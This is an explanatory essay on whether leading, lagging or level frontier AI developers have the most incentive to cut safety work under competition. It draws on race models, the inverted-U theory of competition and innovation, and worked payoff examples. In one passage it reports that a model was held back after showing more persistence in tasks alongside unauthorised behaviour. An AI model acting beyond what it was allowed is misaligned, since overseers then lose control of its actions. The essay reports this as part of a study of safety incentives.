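# Level rivals, laggards and leaders: where competition leads AI developers to cut safety

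## What competitive position means, and what it means to cut safety

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the most capable level of its time. In 2026 these include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, while several Chinese companies, DeepSeek among them, follow some months behind. These companies compete for customers, investors and researchers. They also work to make their models less likely to cause harm, which takes engineers, computer chips and time that could otherwise go to improving their products. Many researchers, and some of the companies' own chief executives, worry that competition leads developers to do less safety work than they otherwise would. This pressure may depend on whether a company is ahead of its rivals, behind them or level with them, and researchers disagree about which position gives a company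 the most reason to cut safety work.

The worry that competition leads developers to cut safety has wide support. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence review that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, that firms investing heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to firms that put speed first. For example, a company that delays a model for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor. Many of the possible harms also fall on third parties, so the developer does not bear the full consequences of rushing. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but according to the same review, researchers know little about how well these work over the long term. This makes it hard to estimate precisely how much risk a developer adds by, say, skipping a month of testing.

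### From a trained model to a released one

Building a leading model starts with pre-training, in which a developer feeds the model enormous quantities of text and other data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Engineers then refine the model's behaviour in post-training, for instance by rewarding good answers. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. By the time the model works, the company has spent most of that money and earned nothing from the model, so each further week before release has an obvious financial cost. Much of the safety work happens in those weeks.

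Testing for dangerous abilities begins earlier, during training. Staff try to find out whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer systems or take over much of the work of AI research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 says that the company generally tests several snapshots, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training, and then judges the release candidate together with the trend across the snapshots. Developers also keep a "helpful-only" version without safeguards to see what the model can do without them. The evidence comes from automated tests, outside assessments, red-teaming (in which specialists attack the system to find its weaknesses) and uplift trials (which measure how much better people perform a task with the model's help). Automated tests mostly use computing power, while uplift trials need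 human participants and take much longer. Anthropic says that it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, because the results would probably not change its assessment.

Outside testing adds another party to the release schedule. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Opus 5 for its ability to carry out cyberattacks and for signs of unwanted behaviour. How much such testers find depends a good deal on how long they have. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), short testing windows suit release deadlines and take up little staff time, but they leave room only for basic methods that catch obvious problems. With longer windows, evaluators can design, debug and run proper tests, and so are more likely to uncover hidden abilities. Longer windows also require more supervision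 by the developer and may delay the release.

If tests find a dangerous ability or cannot rule one out, the developer builds safeguards. For Opus 5, Anthropic used classifiers (separate programs that screen the model's use in real time for weapons-related content), controls on who may have exemptions, payments to people who report ways around the protections, and security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it operates. Some safeguards still burden the developer after launch. Classifiers, for example, use computing power as long as the model is on sale and sometimes block legitimate customers.

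The developer then publishes a safety report, usually called a system card or model card. The one for Opus 5 is more than 190 pages long. Writing it takes staff time, and so does the less visible work of considering the results before anyone acts on them. Results that arrive just before a launch can hardly change it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, asks developers to state how long their safety teams had to consider the findings before deployment, because some past releases allowed only hours or days.

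The last step is deciding whether to release the model to everyone, release it to a limited group, or hold it back. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the version "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. A developer can do every earlier step carefully and still make the wrong decision at this one. In February 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, there was no established way to validate, before release, a developer's judgement that a risk was acceptable.

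Safety effort comes in four forms: time, staff, computing power and willingness to delay. Anthropic used all four in November 2026, when it postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

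### Ahead, behind and level

Suppose researchers give the models of two AI developers, Alder and Birch, the same 100 programming problems. Alder's model solves 60 and Birch's solves 40. Alder is the leader on this measure of capability, and Birch is the laggard, provided it is still trying to catch up. If Birch gave up and rented Alder's model instead, it would be a customer. The gap between them is 20 points. The gap can also be measured in time. If Alder's models reached 40 nine months ago, Birch is nine months behind. Economists who model races often count the gap in steps, so if Alder has released two generations of models since it scored 40, Birch is two steps behind.

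Suppose that a year later Alder scores 80 and Birch 79, and each has a new model in training. The two are neck and neck, or level, because the next release could put either ahead. If Birch has far more paying customers, it leads on revenue while trailing by a point on capability. A claim that "leaders cut safety" is therefore unclear unless its author says which measure they are using.

Position also depends on what each company believes about the other. Alder can see Birch's released products but not the model Birch finished last week. This matters for pacing, which means advancing capability no faster than safety work can keep up. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where two firms choose how fast to advance and a disaster would hurt both.

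The real gaps between developers appear to be short. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He was arguing that his company's six-week delay was a substantial sacrifice, so he had a reason to stress how close the race is. But the same delay does use up a much larger share of a short lead than of a long one. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead but only about a ninth of a one-year lead.

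### Cutting compared with what?

A developer cuts safety when it spends less effort on it than it would have spent without its rival. Suppose Alder tests a model for ten weeks but would have tested it for sixteen if Birch did not exist. Alder has cut six weeks. Birch tests for four weeks and would have done so anyway, because its managers think testing is a waste of money. Birch is the more careless company, but it has not cut safety. An agreement that removed the competitive pressure on both companies would add six weeks to Alder's testing and nothing to Birch's.

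*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) gives a reason to expect a gap between the two amounts. It argues that speed is worth more to a company that is racing than to one that is not, so we should expect a racing company to put less into responsible development. If one company cuts its safety work to move faster, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's worsens, which gives the others a reason to cut too. At the extreme, they may all keep cutting until winning is barely worth the trouble, even after counting the advantages of coming first.

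Competition can also increase safety efforts, because customers leave products that fail. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025), a study of frontier AI, argues that fierce competition should lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident. It also finds that companies neglect forward-looking research into rare catastrophes, which customers don't notice until a catastrophe happens. Competition may thus raise one kind of safety effort within a company and lower another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) sensibly concludes that competition does not always reduce safety, and that anyone who claims it affects testing or release dates has to show this for the specific case.

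Showing that competition caused a developer to cut safety is hard, because nobody can observe the same company in the same year without its rivals. Observers use substitutes for that comparison, and each has a weakness.

One substitute is to compare a company with its own past. OpenAI gave testers six months with GPT-4 but only days with its later model o3, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. People involved described less thorough testing and too few resources, and sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. This is better evidence than most because it includes a reported motive as well as a change in testing time. Still, the comparison does not show how much competition reduced testing. OpenAI already had rivals when it tested GPT-4, so six months does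 not show how long it would have tested without them. Practice or better tools may also explain some of the later reduction, though probably not all of it.

Another substitute is to compare what a company did with what it had planned. Anthropic's postponement appears to have added six weeks to its schedule. A critic objected in techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* that outsiders had not seen the original November date and would not see pre-training begin. Anthropic's account has partial support, because it told prospective investors in October that it was delaying a pre-training run by more than a month. A false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk, so even the critic accepted that the schedule had changed. But even a confirmed date would not show whether Anthropic was cutting safety, because it made its November plan with competitors in view. Without them it might have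 planned for the following summer, and a company can add six weeks to a hurried schedule and still be cutting safety.

It is also hard to tell from a developer's accounts whether it has cut safety. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, and for this reason *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* treats safety investment as hard to separate from improvements in product quality. A company could report a growing safety budget while cutting the safety work that brings in no customers.

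Much of the research on AI races therefore relies on mathematical models and laboratory games, where the researcher sets the rules and so knows the baseline. *To regulate or not* (2019) uses a model because data on the race are lacking. In it, developers need a fixed number of rounds to reach the prize. Safe developers pay a cost in each round and advance at speed 1. Unsafe developers pay nothing and advance at a faster speed, *s*, but may suffer a disaster and lose what they have gained. The researcher can see every safety cut in such a model, but the model cannot show whether real companies face the same payoffs.

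### Who cuts, and whose cutting matters

A company can cut safety a great deal and add little risk if its system is weak or never wins, so we could know exactly which companies cut most and still not know where the danger comes from.

The clearest illustration is a race model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates. Several developers compete to build a transformative system, and each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Choosing a lower level improves a developer's chance of winning. The probability that the world avoids disaster equals the winner's safety level, regardless of the losers' levels. A disaster leaves every competitor with nothing.

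Put numbers on it. Alder has a 90 per cent chance of winning and Birch 10 per cent, and without competition each would choose a safety level of 0.95. If Alder cuts slightly, to 0.90, the added risk of disaster is 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.5 percentage points. If Birch cuts recklessly, to 0.50, the added risk is 0.1 × 0.45, which is also 4.5 points. The small cut by the probable winner does as much damage as the enormous cut by the outsider. If Birch's chance of winning were only 1 per cent, its recklessness would add less than half a point. (These sums hold the chances of winning fixed. A cut also raises the cutter's own chance, so they understate the danger from Birch somewhat.)

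The result depends on the assumption that only the winner's system can harm others. In *To regulate or not*, an unsafe developer can lose its own gains but harms nobody else. Actual harms lie somewhere between these assumptions. A second-rate model can still help a criminal, and Bengio and colleagues point out that if its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, the release is irreversible and the safeguards are easier to remove. A laggard can also increase the danger by influencing the leader. If Alder sees Birch skipping tests and skips some of its own, Birch's conduct has made Alder's system riskier. A count of careless companies is therefore a poor guide to danger without some estimate of how capable their systems are and how their rivals react.

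### Three answers

Researchers have given three different answers to the question of which competitive position leads to the most cutting.

Some argue that competition leads level rivals to cut safety because, when the next step decides who is in front, saving a few weeks on testing can decide the race. Armstrong's model fits this view. Its developers lower their safety to improve their odds, and they are most tempted to do so when a small change in speed can alter the result.

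Those who expect laggards to cut safety argue that a company gives up little by taking risks if it expects to lose by playing safe. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some behavioural evidence for this. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, though they were playing a stylised game rather than running a company.

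Some argue that a company with no close competitor can let its standards slip without losing customers. Others expect a comfortable lead to give it time for safety work. Cutting safety here means spending less on it than the company would without rivals. A leader so far ahead that it ignores its rivals is therefore not cutting safety, and if it spends too little, the cause is neglect rather than competition. A leader cuts safety only when it hurries to stop distant rivals from getting closer.

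## How competition affects innovation effort: the inverted U

Economists who study competition have long focused on its effect on innovation rather than safety. They have asked whether firms do more research and development (R&D) when competition gets tougher, and whether the answer depends on a firm's position relative to its rivals.

Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1943 that competition discourages innovation, because an inventor whose rivals quickly copy the invention cannot earn back its cost. Kenneth Arrow replied in 1962 that a monopolist has a weak reason to invent, since a new product mostly replaces profits it already earns. A firm in a competitive market has no such profits to lose. *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021) reports that most formal theories up to the 1990s supported Schumpeter's view, while better data later tended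 to show more innovation where competition was stronger.

To explain the contradiction, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) argued in *Competition and Innovation* that tougher competition makes level firms put more effort into innovation and laggards less. When competition is weak, the first effect is stronger, so total innovation rises as competition increases. Past some point the second effect is stronger and innovation falls. Economists call this pattern an inverted U, after the shape of its graph.

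### How the model works

Each industry in the model has two firms that make the same product. Their technology improves in steps, and each step lowers the cost of production. The firms are always either level or one step apart, because if a leader takes a further step, the laggard automatically learns the leader's previous technology. A leader therefore gains nothing from R&D and does none.

Each of the other firms chooses an effort level, *n*, the rate at which it takes steps. An effort of 0.5 means one step every two periods on average. Effort costs *n*²/2, so doubling it quadruples the cost. A laggard also catches up at a rate *h* by copying, which is free.

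A leader earns a profit of *p* and a laggard earns nothing. Level firms' profits depend on how hard they compete. If Alder and Birch, the two imaginary AI developers from the previous section, have equally good models and undercut each other without restraint, the price falls to cost and neither makes a profit. If they collude perfectly, they split a leader's profit and each earns *p*/2. Aghion and colleagues measure competition by *D*, the share of a leader's profit that a level firm forgoes, which runs from 0.5 (perfect collusion) to 1 (no collusion). *D* measures how fiercely firms compete when they are level, not whether they are level.

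A firm raises its effort until the last bit of effort costs as much as it brings in. With a cost of *n*²/2, this means that effort equals the value of taking the next step. If firms care about future profits almost as much as present ones, the effort of a level firm, *n*0, satisfies

*n*0²/2 + *h* × *n*0 = *D* × *p*

and solving for *n*0 gives

*n*0 = √(*h*² + 2*Dp*) − *h*.

The right-hand side of the first equation is the profit a firm gains by moving ahead. The firm earns (1 − *D*)*p* while level and *p* as leader, so it gains *Dp*. Tougher competition lowers the profit of level firms but not the leader's, so getting ahead is worth more and both firms work harder. This is the escape-competition effect. Free copying weakens it, because a lead is worth less if the rival can soon catch up.

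The effort of a laggard, *n*1, satisfies

*n*1²/2 + (*h* + *n*0) × *n*1 = (1 − *D*)*p* + *n*0²/2

which gives

*n*1 = √(*h*² + *n*0² + 2*p*) − *h* − *n*0.

The right-hand side of the laggard's first equation is its reward for catching up, which is the profit of a level firm plus the value, after costs, of the chance to move ahead from there. Tougher competition reduces that profit by more than it raises the value of the chance. It also makes level rivals work harder, so a laggard that catches up may soon fall behind again. For both reasons the laggard does less R&D. Aghion and colleagues call this the Schumpeterian effect. It is one form of the discouragement effect, the fall in a laggard's effort when catching up would bring little reward or looks unlikely.

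### A worked example

With the leader's profit set to 1 and the rate of free copying set to 0.5, the formulas give the following results at three levels of competition.

| Competition (*D*) | Effort of a level firm | Effort of a laggard | Share of industries that are level | Total innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 45% | 1.108 |
| 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 35% | 1.154 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 29% | 1.146 |

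A firm's position affects its innovation effort much more when competition is fierce. When competition is weakest, a level firm works only slightly harder than a laggard, but when competition is strongest, it works more than three times as hard.

The fourth column follows from the two before it. An industry stops being level when either firm takes a step, which happens at the rate 2*n*0. It becomes level again when the laggard catches up by research or by copying, which happens at the rate *n*1 + *h*. In the long run, as many industries leave the level state as return to it, so the share that is level is (*n*1 + *h*) / (2*n*0 + *n*1 + *h*). Competition makes industries leave the level state faster and return to it more slowly, so fewer are level at any moment and the average gap between firms grows.

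Total innovation counts the steps that firms take in both kinds of industry, including steps that laggards get by copying. It equals

4*n*0(*n*1 + *h*) / (2*n*0 + *n*1 + *h*).

In the example, it peaks where *D* is about 0.81. When competition is weak, many industries are level, so a rise in competition mostly affects firms that respond by working harder. When competition is intense, most industries have a leader that does no research and a laggard with little reason to catch up, so a further rise mostly discourages the laggards. Aghion and colleagues call this shift in the mix of industries the composition effect.

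The inverted U is shallow. As competition increases, total innovation rises by about 4 per cent to its peak and then falls by less than 1 per cent. Over the same range, level firms' effort rises by 62 per cent and laggards' effort falls by 40 per cent. Competition would seem to hardly matter if we looked only at the total.

With a leader's profit of 1, the formulas give an inverted U only if the rate of free copying is between about 0.2 and 0.66. If copying is harder than that, laggards stay behind for so long that more competition always reduces total innovation. If copying is easier, laggards catch up sooner, so more industries are level at any moment and more competition always raises total innovation.

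### The evidence from British patents

Aghion and colleagues tested the theory on 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by the average number of patents per firm in an industry each year, giving more weight to patents that later patents cited more often. They measured competition by profit margins, with a score of 1 meaning that firms sell at cost and a score of 0.9 meaning that they keep a tenth of their sales as profit. The scores ran from 0.87 to 0.99 across 354 observations, each covering one industry in one year.

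Patents rose with competition up to a score of about 0.95, which was also the median, and then fell. With industry and year held fixed, the published coefficients imply that expected patents were about 30 per cent of their peak at the least competitive score in the sample and about 69 per cent at the most competitive. These differences are far larger than those in the worked example, so the model explains the direction of the curve better than its size.

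Comparing patents with profit margins can mislead, because a firm that invents something may earn higher margins as a result, making an innovative industry look uncompetitive. Aghion and colleagues dealt with this by using changes in competition that came from government policy: the privatisations under Margaret Thatcher, the European single market of 1988, and interventions by the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, the British competition authority. These policies affected different industries in different years and had little obvious connection with how innovative each industry was. The estimates hardly changed when the paper used this method.

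They also checked two further predictions. The first was that competition widens the gap between firms. When margins fell by one percentage point, firms' average distance from the most productive firm in their industry grew by nearly one point. The second was that the curve should be steeper where firms are close together, and it was. The second result matters more for a question about position because it links firms' response to competition with how close their rivals are.

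In *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"* (2025), the statistician Andrew Gelman reanalysed the data. He objected that the original curve could only be a U, upright or inverted, and so could not have shown innovation levelling off. He also thought that it fitted badly in the declining part. Using a more flexible curve, he still found, with a probability above 99 per cent, that innovation first rises and then falls. But his result, like the original, assumes that the curve has the same shape in every industry. This is a strong assumption, and it is hard to check with only 17 industries, some of which have few observations. Gelman also doubts that profit margins and patents are good measures of competition and innovation.

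### A test in the laboratory

Patent data show industry averages, while the theory is about what individual firms do when they are level or behind. Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2018), in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, ran two laboratory experiments to observe this directly. Players could invest in R&D, and a successful investment moved their technology up one step. The experimenters varied competition by changing how much level players earned, as *D* does in the model. Tougher competition led level players to invest significantly more and players who were behind to invest less.

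The experiment avoids the main weakness of the patent data, because participants' inventions could not affect how much competition there was. But it is weaker evidence that companies behave this way. The game's rules came from the theory, so it tests whether people respond to the incentives in the model, but not whether real markets create those incentives.

### The challenge from American data

The largest challenge to the inverted U came from Hashmi (2013), whose *Competition and Innovation* repeated the exercise with publicly traded American manufacturers. He relied on exchange rates, which change the price of foreign goods and so the pressure on domestic firms, rather than on the policy changes used in the British study. He found that more competition went with somewhat less innovation, and this held under many alternative assumptions.

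Hashmi kept the theory but changed the model so that a leader could be more than one step ahead. He showed that the new version can produce either an inverted U or a steady decline, depending on how close together the firms in an industry tend to be. If British firms were closer to each other than American ones, competition would have spurred many level firms in Britain and mostly discouraged laggards in America. He found some support for this in the data, though he accepted that differences between the two samples could also explain the results.

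Studies of other countries have mixed results. In their review, Griffith and Van Reenen list support for the inverted U from South Africa, Switzerland, the Netherlands and France, and contrary or doubtful results from Sweden, Japan and Spain. In 2012, Correa re-examined the statistical model behind the British result and found that competition and innovation rose together before 1982 but had no relationship afterwards. The United States set up a new court for patent appeals in 1982, and the British study had counted US patents. Correa argued that the inverted U came from a badly specified model. Griffith and Van Reenen judge that the inverted U has held up "reasonably well" and that the link between competition and innovation is, on average, more positive than negative. Their verdict is not neutral, since Griffith is one of the five economists who proposed the inverted U, but the review sets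 out the contrary studies.

The Spanish study, by Beneito, Rochina-Barrachina and Sanchis, is especially relevant to laggards because it adds the possibility that an inefficient firm goes bankrupt when competition intensifies. A laggard then has a reason to innovate even if catching up would bring little profit, because otherwise it would have to close. In the 2005 model, a laggard that does nothing earns nothing until free copying lets it catch up. A company that has to keep raising money from investors is less able to wait, and this may offset some or all of competition's discouraging effect.

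The disagreement is mostly about the curve for a whole economy. That curve can change shape between countries because their mix of industries differs, even if level firms and laggards respond the same way everywhere. In a single industry whose leading firms are close together, as the frontier AI developers seem to be, the theory implies that fiercer competition raises the leading firms' R&D effort. It is much less clear how the firms further back would respond.

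### When do laggards give up?

The 2005 model keeps every laggard within one step of the leader, but an AI developer can fall further behind. Older theory on patent races, in which the first firm to finish takes the only prize, allows larger gaps.

Even a very small lead can deter a rival from entering a race. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) considers two firms whose chance of making a discovery grows with the time they have spent on research. The prize is large enough to reward one firm but not to cover the costs of two that both stay to the end. Suppose Alder starts a month before Birch. As long as both keep going, Alder will always have a month's more experience. Eventually, Alder's chances will be good enough to justify continuing against a rival while Birch's are not, and Birch would have to quit. Because both firms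 can see this in advance, Alder has no reason to leave before then and Birch has no reason to start. A one-day lead would have the same effect, even though Birch's chance of making the discovery first would be almost as good as Alder's.

Whether the follower competes depends on whether it can ever become the favourite. If the research has two stages, Birch may get lucky and finish the first one before Alder does. Birch would then be ahead, and Alder might drop out instead. This chance of leapfrogging can make it worthwhile for Birch to compete.

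Fudenberg and colleagues also study a race in which firms choose their pace and learn of each other's progress one period late. In each period a firm can take no step, one step or two, and two steps cost more than twice as much as one. Level firms take two steps at a time, provided the finish is not too far off. If one firm is two or more steps behind, it quits and the leader slows to one step at a time. If the gap is exactly one step, both firms have to be unpredictable, so the outcome is uncertain. Suppose Alder is one step ahead of Birch. If Birch were sure to quit, Alder would slow down, and Birch could then catch up by surprise. If Birch were sure to take two steps, Alder would do the same and Birch would lose.

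In a numerical example, the prize is worth 20, one step costs 1 and a double step costs 3. If Alder and Birch are level with three steps to go, both sprint for two periods and spend 6 each, or 12 together, on a prize that one firm working alone could have won for 3. If Alder has three steps to go and Birch has five, Birch quits and Alder finishes in single steps. In the model's solution when Birch has four to go, Birch gives up with a probability of 8/9 and sprints with a probability of 1/9, while Alder sprints with a probability of 4/7. A firm that is one step behind will therefore probably abandon a race in which level firms would both sprint.

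The result depends on how much the firms know about each other. When each firm can see its rival's progress almost immediately, a follower one step behind always quits, so both firms compete only when they are exactly level. Secrecy keeps laggards in the race because they can hope to catch up before the leader notices.

In other models, the change is more gradual. In Harris and Vickers (1987), *Racing with Uncertainty*, the leader works harder than the follower, and effort rises as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, reach the same conclusion for a two-stage race and find that both firms work harder if the follower catches up.

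Level rivals work hardest in both these models and the inverted-U model, but the models differ on leaders. A leader in the 2005 model does no research, under the assumption that its rival would copy its previous technology at once. But a leader has a reason to continue if it can build on its lead or has yet to reach a finishing line. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), Harris and Vickers showed that the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. So in the economics of innovation, the prediction of how hard a leader works depends on how easily others can copy it and on whether the race has an end.

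### Effort is not safety

None of these models includes safety. A firm decides how much to spend on going faster or, in the patent races, whether to stay in. It has no testing to shorten, and its advances never harm anyone or cause an accident that could cost it its lead. The models therefore cannot show whether level firms' extra effort comes out of profits or out of time that would have gone to testing, or whether a discouraged laggard that spends less on research also spends less on safety. A laggard in the 2005 model also cannot choose riskier research in the hope of a bigger jump, because every success moves it up exactly one step.

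## When a developer gains by cutting safety

In the inverted-U model, tougher competition makes level rivals do more research. The extra research makes their products more dangerous only if it takes time or computing power away from safety work. Even then, a developer has good reason to protect safety work if customers will pay for it, or if an accident would mostly hurt the developer itself.

### Where the extra effort comes from

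The economist Li Gan, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, divides a developer's computing power among research that makes models more capable, research that makes them safer, and serving customers. All three use the same chips, so a developer that wants to do more capability research must take chips from either safety research or customers. Gan starts with half of all computing power going to capability research, 5 per cent to safety and 45 per cent to customers. Moving five percentage points from customers to capability research would cut the computing power that serves customers by a ninth, while taking them from safety would end safety research. Serving customers less reduces revenue at once, but cutting safety may not hurt the developer until something goes wrong.

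Time before a launch is harder to replace. A company can buy more chips, but it cannot release a model while its staff are still deciding whether the model is safe. Safety can also limit the product. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, gives the examples of a self-driving car with a lower top speed and a facial recognition system that a company refuses to build because it could undermine civil liberties.

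Some safety work improves the product, though. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, describes travel agencies whose reputations suffer if their AI customer service chatbots give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Tsoy assumes that additional safety training never makes a model less useful. That is reasonable for training that prevents bad advice, but less so for a filter that sometimes blocks legitimate customers, and it doesn't apply to a delay. Askell and colleagues accept that safety work may speed up development a little. Their argument requires only that other uses of the same money would speed it up more.

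### Whether customers pay for safety

Competition can also increase safety effort, because customers leave products that fail. Tsoy models this with one provider that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses. The provider first chooses how much safety training to do. Each business then negotiates a fee, does more safety training and competes for customers. Accidents raise a business's costs, so a business with fewer accidents can take sales from its rivals.

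Suppose two businesses sell fairly similar products, and each has costs equal to 40 per cent of the highest price anyone would pay. If one cuts its costs by a quarter through better safety training, Tsoy's formulas imply that its profit rises by about half and its rival's falls by about a tenth. Because each business ignores the loss to its rival, they generally invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profit.

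The provider may invest too little in safety because its safety training helps every business that uses the model, but it receives only part of that benefit through its fees. Frontier developers are usually the providers. Tsoy's main economic model has only one provider, so it doesn't cover competition between frontier developers. It also covers everyday errors rather than catastrophes.

Customers also have to know how safe a product is. Askell and colleagues compare AI with aviation software, whose safety passengers cannot judge for themselves. Waiting to see which products cause accidents is a poor method if the first serious accident is irreversible. The developer may not know how safe its product is either, and if it is too confident, it will underinvest in safety without meaning to. Drug companies also gain by reaching the market first, but they do not generally race to the bottom on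 safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure make established industries bear more of the cost of their failures.

### Private and shared risk

Private risk is harm that falls on the developer that caused it, such as lost customers or a ruined reputation. Shared risk also falls on rivals and everyone else. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault. Askell and colleagues point out that the fault could have injured pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of someone using an AI system to make sexual images of a person without their consent, where the victim suffers much of the harm. Companies have less reason to prevent harms that are widespread, delayed or hard to trace.

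A company also cannot lose more than it has. An accident that does damage worth a hundred times the company's assets costs its owners the same as one that does damage equal to those assets. Start-ups may have even less reason for caution because, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, they probably feel pressure to survive as well as to win.

Shared risk still gives a developer some reason to be careful, since a catastrophe could destroy its own business, but no financial reason to consider the harm to others. Researchers model shared risk in different ways. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), it depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. The players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* faced only private risk, so the experiment cannot show whether people take more chances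 when others would share the damage.

### The condition for cutting

A developer that thinks only of its own interests gains by cutting safety when

A developer gains by cutting safety when (extra chance of winning) × (value of winning − value of losing) > (extra chance of disaster) × (what the developer would expect to have if no disaster happened).

The left side is the benefit of moving faster, and the right side is the extra harm that the developer itself bears. The condition does not include harm to anyone else.

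A developer's position affects both what it gains and what it risks by cutting safety. Doing so raises its chance of winning most when rivals are close. Winning matters less to a laggard with other profitable products than to one that would go bankrupt if it lost. A leader loses more in a disaster than a laggard does, because it could otherwise expect to end up with more.

In an invented example, winning the race is worth 100 and losing it 20. Cutting safety increases a developer's chance of winning but adds a 5 per cent chance of ending with nothing. A careful level developer has a 50 per cent chance of winning, so it can expect 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60. Cutting safety raises that chance to 60 per cent, which would be worth 68 without the added risk. With the risk it is worth 0.95 × 68 = 64.6, so the developer can expect to gain 4.6 by cutting safety.

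| Position | Chance of winning, careful | Chance of winning, cutting | Value if careful | Value if cutting | Change | Highest added risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 50% | 60% | 60.0 | 64.6 | +4.6 | 11.8% |
| Close laggard | 25% | 35% | 40.0 | 45.6 | +5.6 | 16.7% |
| Leader | 90% | 93% | 92.0 | 89.7 | −2.3 | 2.5% |
| Distant laggard | 1% | 2% | 20.8 | 20.5 | −0.3 | 3.7% |

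The close laggard gains most from cutting safety because it has less to lose than the level developer. Cutting raises the chance of winning by ten points for both, which is worth 8 to each, but the expected loss from the added risk is 3.4 for the level developer and only 2.4 for the close laggard. The leader has much more to lose and can improve its chances only slightly. The distant laggard has little to lose but gains almost nothing by cutting safety.

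The ranking depends on how much cutting improves each developer's chance of winning. The example assumes that it adds as many percentage points to the close laggard's chance as to the level developer's. Suppose instead that the time saved multiplies everyone's odds of winning by 1.5, which is how a fixed head start works in Gan's model. The level developer's odds rise from 1:1 to 3:2, a 60 per cent chance as before. The close laggard's odds rise from 1:3 to 1:2, only a 33 per cent chance. The level developer still gains 4.6 by cutting, but the laggard now gains 4.3.

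Under other assumptions, developers that had no reason to cut safety also gain by cutting it. If the loser gets nothing, perhaps because it has to close, cutting raises the distant laggard's expected value from 1 to 1.9. Cutting also raises the leader's expected value, from 92 to about 93.5, if it adds only a 1 per cent chance of disaster. To tell whether a developer will cut safety, we therefore need to know how much the saved time improves its chances, what it would keep if it lost, and how likely it thinks a disaster is, as well as its position.

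### When rivals respond to each other

So far, only one developer has been choosing whether to cut safety. If its rival can also cut, both may end up worse off than if neither had. Suppose Alder and Birch are level and have the payoffs above, but a disaster caused by either leaves both with nothing. If both cut, neither gets ahead, and each adds its own 5 per cent risk of disaster. In the table below, the first number in each pair is Alder's expected value and the second is Birch's.

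| | Birch is careful | Birch cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Alder is careful | 60.0, 60.0 | 49.4, 64.6 |
| Alder cuts | 64.6, 49.4 | 54.2, 54.2 |

Alder and Birch each do better by cutting safety, whatever the other does. Each therefore ends with 54.2 when both could have had 60. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, in which companies would all be better off cooperating but each expects to do better by not cooperating. Cooperating here means keeping safety work at an acceptable level. Alder and Birch could still compete on everything else.

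According to Askell and colleagues, companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other to do so and value the result. It also helps if a company loses little when its rival cheats, gains little by cheating itself, and expects a bad outcome if everyone cheats. Trust alone would not be enough for Alder and Birch, since Alder gains by cutting even if it is certain that Birch will be careful. But suppose a regulator could detect cutting and impose a penalty worth 5. If Birch is careful, Alder would then get 59.6 by cutting and 60 by being careful. If Birch cuts, Alder would get 49.2 by cutting and 49.4 by being careful. Both companies would therefore do better to be careful. An agreement that the winner gives 30 of its 100 to the loser would also work, because it would reduce the difference between winning and losing from 80 to 20.

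According to Askell and colleagues, the problem is harder to solve when the leading companies are close together, because each has more to gain by cheating and so less reason to trust the others. To address this, OpenAI promised in 2018 that if another safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing and help that project.

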